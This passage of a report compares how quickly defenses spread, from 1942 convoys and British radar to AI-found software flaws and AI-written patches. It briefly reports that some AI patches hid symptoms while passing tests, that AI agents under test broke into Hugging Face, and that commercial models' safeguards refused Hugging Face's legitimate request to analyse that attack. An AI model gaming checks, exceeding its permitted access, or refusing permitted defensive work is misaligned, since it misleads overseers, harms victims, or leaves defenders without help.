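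Eliot Cohen and John Gooch put less weight on King's personality in *Military Misfortunes* (1990). The 1942 campaign is one of the book's five cases, according to Doughty's *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes*. Sloan (2019) quotes the book's three kinds of military failure: "a failure to learn, a failure to anticipate, and a failure to adapt". Cohen and Gooch class the American campaign as a failure to learn. In their account, the US Navy copied British equipment and tactics but not British organization. The British had one center that tracked U-boats, rerouted ships and worked closely with the people directing escorts and aircraft. American responsibilities were split among the Atlantic Fleet, the regional commands and the army's air units, which had no antisubmarine training. The navy did not create a comparable central organization, Tenth Fleet, until May 1943.

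King's shortage of escorts explains why the first convoys would have been thin and limited to a few routes. It doesn't fully explain why the navy spent four months on patrols that failed to protect shipping, or why coastal towns kept their lights on until April, since a blackout didn't require destroyers. The knowledge that convoys worked was available in 1942, unlike in 1917. The navy lacked some of what it needed, but it also set too high a standard for starting convoys, and nobody had the authority to coordinate the separate efforts.

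### British radar: five years from trial to battle

British air defense shows how quickly a government can field a new technology before a war. On February 26, 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins parked a van of receiving equipment near a BBC radio transmitter at Daventry. They detected a bomber about eight miles away by picking up the radio waves it reflected.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1935 | The Daventry trial succeeds |
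| December 1935 | The Treasury pays for the first five stations |
| August 1936 | Fighter pilots begin interception trials at Biggin Hill |
| August 1937 | The government approves a chain of about 20 stations |
| September 1938 | The first five stations watch the approaches to London |
| Spring 1939 | The chain begins a continuous watch |
| Summer 1940 | The system directs fighters in the Battle of Britain |

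The whole process took a little over five years, but Daventry proved only that a usable defense was possible. The full chain was running day and night about 20 months after it was approved, and in that time workers had to build tall steel masts along the coast.

Everyone involved was preparing for German bombers, so the engineers knew what radar had to detect and from which direction. Radar also had one main owner, the Air Ministry, which paid for the research, built the stations and commanded the fighters. Hugh Dowding, who had supported the first trials as the ministry's head of research, took charge of Fighter Command in 1936 and became radar's main user.

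The air force also worked out how to use radar while scientists were still building it. At Biggin Hill, controllers received simulated radar reports of approaching aircraft and practiced guiding fighters to them by radio. By 1940 the reports followed a set route:

1. A coastal station measured the distance, direction and approximate height of the aircraft and telephoned a central filter room.
2. Staff there compared reports from neighboring stations, removed duplicates and identified friendly aircraft where they could.
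3. They passed a single track to operations rooms, where staff moved markers across a map.
4. Commanders chose which squadrons to send, and local controllers guided the pilots by radio.
5. Human observers followed the raid once it crossed the coast, because the radar faced out to sea.

Watson-Watt also accepted an imperfect design. His rule was to provide the third-best, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. He used long radio waves because suitable equipment already existed, although shorter waves would have given a sharper picture.

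Historians differ on how much credit radar itself deserves. John Ferris, who has studied British air defense before 1935, traces much of the system to the defense of London in the First World War, which already had observers, telephone lines and plotting rooms. On that view, Britain adopted radar quickly because it replaced only the part of a working system that detected aircraft, so the five years are a weaker model for a country starting from nothing.

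The system's users also had time to correct its mistakes. On September 6, 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, a false alarm sent fighters up over the Thames estuary. Controllers mistook some of them for the enemy, and British pilots shot down two British planes, killing one man. Fighter Command had ten months to improve how it identified friendly aircraft before the main German attack.

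### Opana: a warning with nowhere to go

On December 7, 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running a mobile radar set at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at 7:00 a.m., but they kept the set on to practice while they waited for a truck. At 7:02 they saw the largest group of aircraft they had seen on the screen, more than 130 miles to the north. It was the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which began about 50 minutes later.

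The privates telephoned the army's information center, where most of the staff had left at 7:00. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a pilot on only his second shift there, took the call. The privates did not tell him how large the group of aircraft was. He knew American bombers were due from California that morning and told them not to worry.

Tyler had no good way to check, because the center had no navy representative on duty to say where friendly planes were and no officer assigned to identify aircraft. He also had no authority to launch fighters, most of which needed hours to get ready. If he had recognized the raid, gun crews could have prepared and ships could have closed their watertight doors, but few planes could have taken off in time.

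Hawaii had the radar, and some officers there had studied the British system and were pressing for a properly staffed center. But the army was still using the radar mainly for training and ran it for only a few hours each morning, and its Signal Corps had not yet handed control of the center to the air commanders who would use it. Opana also produced useful information after the attack began, when it tracked Japanese planes flying back north toward their carriers, but the report didn't reach the navy, which searched mostly to the south and west.

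## AI-found flaws and AI-written fixes, 2025–2026

AI finds software flaws much faster than people can, and it can write some patches within an hour, but people still have to confirm the flaws, review the patches and install them. For many software maintainers, the situation is similar to the one at Opana, where the radar worked but nobody was ready to act on its warning. There is little independent evidence that AI has made installation any faster.

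### Finding flaws and confirming them

Discovery has sped up the most. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

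Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could also help attackers. In April 2026 the company gave selected organizations access under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which had flagged 23,019 possible flaws by May 22.

Confirming those flaws takes much longer. Security firms working with Anthropic reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws, or 17%, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). They judged 94% of those to be real, so false alarms caused little of the delay.

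### Project Glasswing: thousands of reports, hundreds of patches

By May 22, Anthropic estimated, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). It gave three reasons for the low number:

- Many reports were recent. Maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and it expected many more patches in that time.
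- Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.
- Maintainers were overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The table covers flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May counts of reports, projects and patches.

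| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The 90-day window can't explain the November figure, because by then maintainers had known about the flaws in the May column for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of them would still have been open. The true share could be lower, since Anthropic's count may still omit some patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company later stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings.

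Between the two dates, the totals rose by about 21 reports and three patches a day. The number of reported flaws with no known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Maintainers often answer quickly. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira, which found that the median time to acknowledge a report was about five hours in the program's first weeks. The delay comes afterward, when someone has to understand the flaw, write a patch and test it. Maintainers also confirm many of the flaws themselves. Anthropic sent them 63% of its reports without an outside firm's review, in some cases because they had asked for the unchecked findings.

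Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

All these patches are upstream fixes, and Anthropic warns that its count doesn't show how widely users have installed them. One patched flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. As with Heartbleed, owners of devices that contain the library probably have to wait for an update from the manufacturer.

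### Doubts about the counts

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In September, the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people didn't check it enough, but the published data don't explain the difference. Most reported flaws were still unpatched by either count, since the two numbers are only 7% and 15% of the 2,736 findings then in the ledger.

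The doubts about severity matter more. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, some of the unpatched flaws are less urgent than they appeared from Anthropic's early figures, and leaving them for later may be reasonable. VulnCheck sells its own data on vulnerabilities, but it took both sets of ratings from Anthropic's ledger.

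Garrity also questions how many of the findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic withdraws an entry and replaces it with a new one when someone edits its details, so a withdrawn entry need not be a false alarm. However, Anthropic's count of "true positives" includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed only one as a vulnerability.

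In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has since added many findings to the ledger, but it reveals a finding's details only after the disclosure window closes.

### Why companies patch their own code faster

Businesses that used AI on their own software report much faster results. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic says customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. The company did not say how serious the flaws were or how many the tool had found, so the figure doesn't show what share customers fixed.

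Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign the repair to an engineer who is paid to work on that code. The engineer can ask colleagues what the code is supposed to do, run the company's private tests, and often deploy the fix the same day. The company can also set its own priorities and doesn't have to arrange a confidential disclosure with anyone.

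An open-source maintainer gets the report from a stranger and may work on the project only in the evenings. They have to check that the flaw is real, find a fix that works for users with many different setups, and agree on a publication date. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a suggested patch when it has one and tries to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain. The patch saves the maintainer some coding, but they still have to review it and are responsible if it breaks something.

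Firefox is also open source, yet Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version. Mozilla pays engineers who control the code and can send the new version to users automatically. Paid staff and control over the code therefore seem to matter more than whether the code is public.

### Do AI-written patches work?

The largest public test of AI patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

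The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. C is the language of a lot of older and lower-level software.

Automatic tests can miss a bad patch. Zhang, Park and colleagues studied the final in *SoK* (2026, not the RPKI survey with the same short title). For each planted flaw, they gave two simpler AI agents an input that triggered it and let each agent try three times. A patch passed if the program still built, no longer failed on that input and passed its usual tests. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed and found mistakes in 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

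Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, such as one that stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of iterations. Others changed what the program did, or blocked one path to the flaw but missed another. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models may do better. Among five finalists, the share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23% to 100%. The more accurate systems used extra checks, such as testing a patch against several triggering inputs or running the patched program on many random inputs.

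In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI patching system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed every patch before sending it. The 72 fixes don't show how reliable CodeMender is on its own, because the count leaves out any patches the reviewers rejected.

Studies from 2026 give mixed results:

- *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) tested AI-written security patches and found that 51.4% neither removed the flaw nor kept the program working properly. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. Only 79 patches, about a quarter, were fully correct.
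- Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, ran a pilot in which eight PhD students patched flaws with and without an AI assistant. They took 13.8 minutes on average with it and 15.6 without. Half of the patches written with AI passed the security tests, compared with 44% of the others. The pilot was far too small for that difference to mean much, and it used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. The researchers plan a full study with 60 developers.

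A wrong patch can pass every automatic test, so someone who knows the program should read every patch, which reduces the time saved. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write a patch and two hours to review one. If AI writes the patches and the engineer rejects 40% of them and writes those fixes from scratch, the average is 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 hours per patch. That is a useful saving, but much smaller than comparing eight hours with 45 minutes suggests.

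### Testing, scheduling and finding the owner

After the maintainers publish a patch, each organization that uses the software has to install it. AI could help with every part of that job:

- **Testing.** It could write and run tests to check that the patch doesn't break the organization's other programs.
- **Scheduling.** It could study usage records and suggest a time when few people need the system.
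- **Rollback.** It could watch for errors after the change and restore the old version.
- **Finding the owner.** It could search purchase records and old messages to find out who is responsible for a neglected server.

According to Help Net Security's account of the Tuskira analysis, testing an update to an ordinary software package commonly takes two to six weeks, and longer for embedded or regulated products. Tuskira estimates that the whole process, from a private report to an installed fix, takes three to five months. It based that range on the usual stages, not on measurements at real companies.

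The closest thing to a field measurement comes from HackerOne, a security vendor that pays outside researchers to find flaws in its customers' systems. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, its chief executive writes that customers fixed critical vulnerabilities about 50% faster than a year earlier, while their backlog of unresolved critical flaws grew almost 29-fold. These are the vendor's own figures, and he doesn't claim that AI caused the faster repairs. If the 50% covers only flaws that customers fixed, it also leaves out the backlog.

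Similarly, in a survey by ProjectDiscovery, which sells security testing tools, three in four security teams said their backlog had grown over the past year (Help Net Security, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings they haven't confirmed*). Just over a third said AI was helping them sort findings faster, while nearly half said it was giving them more to sort.

Faster discovery can still leave a lot of work, as Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security-testing company BreachLock, explains in SC Media. One researcher can find a flaw for the whole industry, but each organization has to work out whether the flaw affects its systems and who should fix it. Suppose AI saves a maintainer eight hours of writing a patch, and 10,000 organizations then spend two hours each checking and installing it. That is 20,000 hours of work, and saving each organization 10 minutes would save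 about 200 times as much time as AI saved the maintainer. Sehgal's company sells help with this kind of checking, but his argument doesn't depend on its products.

Tuskira gives the example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of nginx, a common web server program, and learns of a critical flaw in it. Only some copies include the faulty feature, and fewer have it switched on and open to the internet. Three copies need an emergency fix, and the rest can wait for normal maintenance. AI could do this sorting quickly, but only if the company has an accurate list of its servers and their settings.

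AI is also increasing the number of patches that organizations have to install. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of firewalls and other security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic presents this as progress, and it is for the software's developers, but it also gives a hospital's IT staff more changes to test.

An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, said health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If writing the patch takes two weeks of that time, using AI to write it in 45 minutes would still leave a delay of about 477 days.

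Organizations also have good reason to be careful about letting AI install patches. A program that can change every server needs the same broad permissions an intruder would want, and one faulty change could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's did. Organizations can limit the risk by releasing changes in stages and requiring a person's approval for the most important machines.

### Who got the strongest tools first

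The first organizations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly large technology companies. Anthropic's main *Project Glasswing* page (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the program's launch partners. More than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access in April.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than a town's water utility serves. On October 6, Anthropic opened a three-level access program for qualifying security professionals, but many small utilities have no security professional to apply.

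This order was defensible. A utility usually doesn't write its own software, so it gains more from Microsoft or the maker of its control equipment finding a flaw than from having a flaw-finding model itself. Wider access would also have given more people a chance to misuse the model. But vendors' early access helps a utility only after someone installs the resulting patches there, and the program did not supply people to do that.

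Government help for smaller defenders came later. In June 2026, an executive order directed CISA to help federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools. In July, the administration announced Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, but it was unclear how Gold Eagle would help organizations that couldn't fix the flaws reported to them. In August, a policy review by Aspen Digital (2026) found that the government had put more effort into restricting powerful models than into helping critical infrastructure defend itself. Federal agencies must also buy and authorize an AI tool before using it, even though BOD 26-04 now gives them as little as three days to fix some flaws.

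Some government systems got early attention. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?* (2026), an opinion article by a security marketer, reports that a Mythos-class model found critical flaws in classified US government software during testing.

Defenders can also be refused AI help when they need it most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalog of useful models, but warns that defenders also need training and worked examples, because many can't judge whether a model's findings are right.

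### Patching without the vendor

If AI can write patches, an organization might not have to wait for the vendor. Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier describe this possibility, which they call speculation, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They imagine a "self-healing network" in which an organization's own AI agents find flaws in the software it runs, including commercial products, and install their own patches.

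AI-written patches could greatly benefit systems whose vendor is slow or has gone out of business. A clinic that uses an abandoned booking program will never get an official patch, so even an imperfect AI-written one might be better than none.

The essay lists several problems, including whether the patches would be correct and compatible with other software, and who would be liable for damage if they failed. An outsider usually can't see a commercial program's source code or run the vendor's private tests. AI agents that had the source code and tests for the AI Cyber Challenge still wrote many wrong patches that passed the automatic checks, so a clinic with neither would find mistakes even harder to catch.

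Compatibility gets harder to maintain over time. If a clinic's AI patches its booking program in March and the vendor releases an update in May, the update may erase the patch, conflict with it, or fail to install. If 1,000 clinics have each made their own change, the vendor has 1,000 slightly different versions to support and can't test its next update on all of them.

Liability is the hardest problem to solve with better AI. If the patched program loses patient records, the vendor can blame the clinic for changing the product, the clinic can blame the company that sold the AI tool, and that company can point to a contract that limits its responsibility. The vendor may also refuse further support. A bad patch to an infusion pump or another medical device could injure a patient, and the clinic would have bypassed the validation that the maker must do.

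An organization can avoid some of these problems by asking AI for a protection that leaves the program unchanged, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack until the vendor releases a patch. The organization can remove the rule if something goes wrong, but the rule has the same weaknesses as the filters that hosting companies used against the React flaw.

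## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Owners of popular websites fixed about half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed within two days, while low-income countries took 21 years on average just to start using the hepatitis B vaccine. In the table, "half" means about half of the people, machines or organizations that needed the defense. Cells are empty where the evidence doesn't settle the answer.

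| Defense | Available | Half had it | Tail | Slowest stage | Who controlled installation | What sped it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed patch | April 2014 | About 2 days (popular sites) | 3.1% of popular encrypted sites after 8 weeks | Installation: replacing keys | Site operators, device makers | Publicity, emailed lists of machines |
| EternalBlue patch, NHS | March 2017 | | 34 of 236 trusts infected in May 2017 | Recognition | Each trust | The WannaCry attack |
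| Log4Shell patch | December 2021 | By October 2022 | 72% of organizations had a vulnerable machine in October 2022 | Installation: finding copies | Users and their vendors | |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | Not by 2025 | 93% of names | Installation | Name owners, DNS companies, resolver operators | Discounts for signed names |
| RPKI | 2011 | Records: 2024. Rejecting bad routes: not by 2026 | 73% of measurement points didn't reject bad routes in 2026 | Installation: rejecting bad routes | Address holders, network operators | Registries hosting the service |
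| MFA | About 2011 | By 2023 (Okta's customers) | 30% of the same group in 2025 | Recognition | Account owners, then providers | Compulsory enrollment |
| Chrome updates, to 2012 | Each release | 15 days | 10% of machines after 246 days | | Vendor | No action needed from users |
| MongoDB patch, hosted | December 2025 | Within 6 days of discovery | None reported | | Provider | Patching before disclosure |
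| Patches for KEV flaws | Each release | Within 28 days (Qualys customers) | 9% of cases after a year | | Each organization | Deadlines combined with scans |
| DMARC email policy | 2012 | About 2025 | 52% of leading domains | | Domain owners | Google and Yahoo rejecting mail |
| Pacemaker and defibrillator updates | 2017–2018 | Not by September 2019 | About 75% of implants | Approval by doctors and patients | Doctors and patients | |
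| 737 MAX fix | November 2020 | | | Approval | Airlines | |
| ADS-B | 2010 | | | | Aircraft owners | A 2020 deadline |
| Oconee's digital protection system | 2000 | 2012–2013 | None after 2013 | Approval | Plant owner | |
| Replacing ten critical federal systems | | Not by February 2025 | Seven of ten | | Agencies | |
| COVID-19 vaccines, US | December 2020 | August 2021 | 46% in September 2021 | Installation | Governments, patients | Overlapping trials, advance purchases |
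| COVID-19 vaccines, low-income countries | December 2020 | Not by November 2023 | 71% | Installation: supply, then delivery | Governments, patients | Donated doses |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, low-income countries | 1982 | | | Payment | Governments | Gavi's funding |
| RTS,S malaria vaccine | 2015 | | | Approval | Governments | |
| Mpox vaccine, Congo | 2019 | | | Recognition | Government, donors | Emergency declaration |
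| Sewage testing, US | 2020 | Peaked at 47% in 2022 | 58% of people in June 2026 | | Health departments | Emergency money |
| Metagenomic sequencing of sewage | | Not by 2026 | | | | |
| BioWatch replacement | Never | | | Creation | DHS | |
| Merchant convoys, Britain | By late 1916 | | | Approval | Admiralty | A recount of voyages, results from the coal trade |
| Convoys, American waters | January 1942 | About mid-1942 | 20% of ships in July–September | Approval | US Navy | |
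| British radar | 1935 | By spring 1939 | | | Air Ministry | One owner, a deliberately imperfect design |
| Fixes for flaws Claude found | | Not by November 2026 | 88% of reported flaws | Creation | Maintainers | Paid engineers |

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The cases differ most clearly in whether one party can install the defense for everyone. MongoDB patched hundreds of thousands of hosted databases within days, and a few hosting companies accounted for about half of the two-month drop in servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. The British Admiralty could also order convoys on its own authority, but it took six months to approve them. Central control replaces thousands of decisions with one, which helps only if the people in charge decide quickly.

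Defenses also spread more easily when the first adopter benefits without waiting for anyone else. That helps explain why TLS overtook DNSSEC on the web. But few people turned on MFA while it was optional, even though it protects the first person who does. RPKI records spread more easily than this factor would predict, because publishing one takes little effort.

People accept a change more readily if they can try it on a small scale and undo it. *Promoting Integrated Care through a Global Treatment Budget*, a study of German mental health care, found that a new care model spread poorly despite clear advantages, partly because hospitals could not easily test or reverse it. Changes to aircraft and pacemaker software are similarly hard to test or reverse. A vaccination can't be undone either, yet half of Americans were fully vaccinated less than eight months after the first COVID-19 vaccines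 became available. In that case, the danger of waiting was obvious, and large trials had already measured much of the vaccines' risks.

A deadline works best when someone checks whether people meet it. Google's servers check every message, and many more domains published a DMARC policy after Google and Yahoo announced their rules. CISA's 45-day deadline for securing network devices had much less effect, because some agencies had to buy new equipment first.

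Visible losses can also end a delay, as those from WannaCry did for some NHS practices. They were not enough on the American coast in 1942, where the navy took four months to start regular convoys. Britain built its radar chain before the war started, so an expected attack can be enough to get a defense built if the people responsible agree on what is coming.

Organizations that know what they own can start repairs sooner, but they may still take years to finish. After Log4Shell, many had trouble finding their copies of the Log4j library. Agencies knew which ten federal systems GAO wanted them to modernize, yet they finished only three in almost six years.

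These factors are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A hosting company, for example, controls installation, knows where its servers are and can often restore an old version. Within Firefox, silent updates made much less difference than the gap between Chrome and Flash suggests. Control over installation probably matters a lot, but the biggest gaps in the table exaggerate its effect.

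### Why no single remedy fits all

Speeding up one stage can save no more time than that stage takes. The FDA's review took only about 3% of the time needed to develop Moderna's vaccine and vaccinate half of Americans, so a faster review could have made almost no difference. For the 737 MAX, approval took more than 90% of the time between Boeing's announcement that its software was complete and the first US passenger flight. A faster regulator could have shortened that period considerably, although Boeing was still correcting the software for part of it.

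Funding speeds adoption only where a lack of money is delaying it. Gavi's funding sped up hepatitis B vaccination because poor countries could not easily pay for it. More money would not have led the Admiralty to adopt convoys in January 1917, because it still believed that grouping ships made them easier to sink.

The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN agency for patents and other intellectual property, likewise warns against using the same policy for every technology. Genetically modified cotton reached 80% of cotton land in about ten years in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler. Solar power took more than 50 years to reach a meaningful market share. WIPO attributes such differences partly to cost and the need for new infrastructure, which faster approval would not remove.

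The slowest stage can differ even for two parts of the same repair. Administrators patched Heartbleed quickly but replaced certificates slowly. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggests that patching was routine for them, while handling certificates was unfamiliar and mostly manual.

### How long other technologies take to spread

Economists have measured the spread of ordinary technologies over much longer periods. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

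Records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Growth is usually fast at first and then slows, so a country where it is slowing faster than in another probably started later. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method is rough. In their 2008 draft, which put the average lag at 47 years and the median at 35, they had to discard 394 of 1,278 estimates because those estimates implied adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

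According to the draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. The rest was shared between the two or unexplained. A slow rollout may therefore have more to do with the technology than with the country adopting it.

Adoption lags have shortened. In the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 51 years for telephones, 14 for personal computers and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

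Part of that decline comes from the method. The data end in 2023 and 4G started in 2009, so no country could have a measured lag of more than 14 years, and countries that still lacked 4G are missing from the average. Mean time to remediate has the same flaw when it leaves out unpatched machines. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, which had decades longer to reach late adopters, so a large part of the decline is probably real.

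A recent invention can still spread slowly. In Fink and colleagues' data, oxygen steelmaking, dating from 1950, took 14 years to reach the average country, while solar cells, dating from 1954, took 56. The 56 years are counted from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, long before solar power was cheap, so some of that time was spent making it worth adopting.

### Arrival is not coverage

A country counts as having adopted a technology even if few people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates a technology's arrival in a country from how heavily the country uses it. Across 25 technologies, it found that poor countries had been catching up on arrival while falling further behind on use. Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap has narrowed or reversed for recent mobile networks.

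COVID-19 vaccines followed the older pattern. *Global disparities in the introduction, scale-up, and effectiveness evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines* found that half of the countries in the richest quarter had given a first dose by December 30, 2020, and half of those in the poorest quarter had done so by March 15, 2021, a gap of only 75 days. But almost three years later, just 29% of people in low-income countries had received two doses.

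*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) finds that countries that are slow to adopt one technology tend to be slow with others. Vaccines don't always follow that pattern. *Status of New Vaccine Introduction* reports that in 2021, 71% of low-income countries and 12% of high-income countries had not introduced the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. For the rotavirus vaccine, the figures were 25% and 49%. Rotavirus kills far more children in poor countries. Similarly, Brooks and colleagues found that six years after insecticide-treated bed nets were approved, low-income countries were more likely than richer ones to have begun using them.

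### Does this research cover defenses?

None of the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study is a defense, nor is any of the 31 in Fink and colleagues' study. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes the wider collection behind both studies, which includes childhood vaccination rates, but Comin and Hobijn did not estimate adoption lags for them. The 45-year average is therefore not a forecast of how long a patch or a vaccine will take to be adopted.

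Defenses may spread more slowly than other technologies. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argues that people are slow to adopt measures against future harm partly because the reward comes later. A new phone is useful the same day, while the owner of a burglar alarm may never know whether it stopped anyone. This fits the low use of optional MFA, but few researchers have tested the idea outside health. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* lists information security among the few other fields with such studies.

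The defenses in the table show no steady trend toward shorter lags. Vaccines reached poor countries faster after Gavi was created, but the median time Verizon reports for fully patching a known exploited flaw rose in the latest year.

### Problems with the sample

Failures get more attention than successes. Officials investigated WannaCry in detail, but they rarely investigate when an update reaches millions of computers and no attack follows. Even a fair sample of attacks would overrepresent slow patches. Suppose owners take 10 days to install 950 patches and 100 days to install another 50, and attacks are equally likely on every day that a patch is missing. The slow patches are 5% of the total, but they account for 5,000 of the 14,500 days of exposure, so about a third of the attacks would involve them.

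The lags in the table also start from different events. DNSSEC's lag is measured from its first standard in 1997, but it would be 13 years shorter if measured from 2010, when resolvers could first check signatures from the DNS root down. Luthra and colleagues show the same effect for six vaccines. The median time to first use in a Gavi-supported country is 7.4 years from the earliest milestone, two years longer than from the first license. For some vaccines, the earliest milestone was an expert recommendation made before licensing.

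The share of systems left unpatched depends on which systems researchers count. A month after Heartbleed became public, Errata Security (2014), a security blog, found about 300,000 vulnerable systems. They made up 20% of the systems that had the Heartbeat feature switched on, but about 1.4% of the 22 million that answered the scan.

Some of the defenses that were adopted slowly were also poor, or unnecessary for the people who declined them. Large companies that left their domain names unsigned already had TLS, and some heart patients may have been right to wait for a safer update. If DHS had rushed to install its BioWatch replacement, it would have shortened the lag but spent billions of dollars on a system whose benefits didn't justify the cost.

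## What the record predicts for AI-enabled defenses

If AI could write patches and exploits instantly, attackers would gain more than defenders, because organizations would still take months to install the patches. Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached this result with a mathematical model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

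### A model of patching against attack

The model estimates what share of systems attackers can break into t days after a flaw becomes public. A system is exposed if its owner hasn't installed a patch and someone has written an exploit. Lohn and Jackson took three inputs from earlier studies:

- Patch writing. The chance that developers have released a patch by day t is 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). This is a Weibull distribution, a common way to describe waiting times. Developers write half of the patches within about 10 days but take 79 days to reach 90%.
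- Installation. Once a patch exists, owners have installed it on a share 1 − e^(−t/144) of systems after t days, which means half of them after 100 days. This input comes from the study of Chrome, Flash and other Windows programs by Nappa and colleagues, whose data end in 2012.
- Exploit writing. The chance that someone has written an exploit by day t is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t). It reaches 50% at about day 50.

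A system gets its patch only after two waits, one for the developers and one for the owner. The share patched by day t is therefore

∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (1 − e^(−(t−s)/144)) ds,

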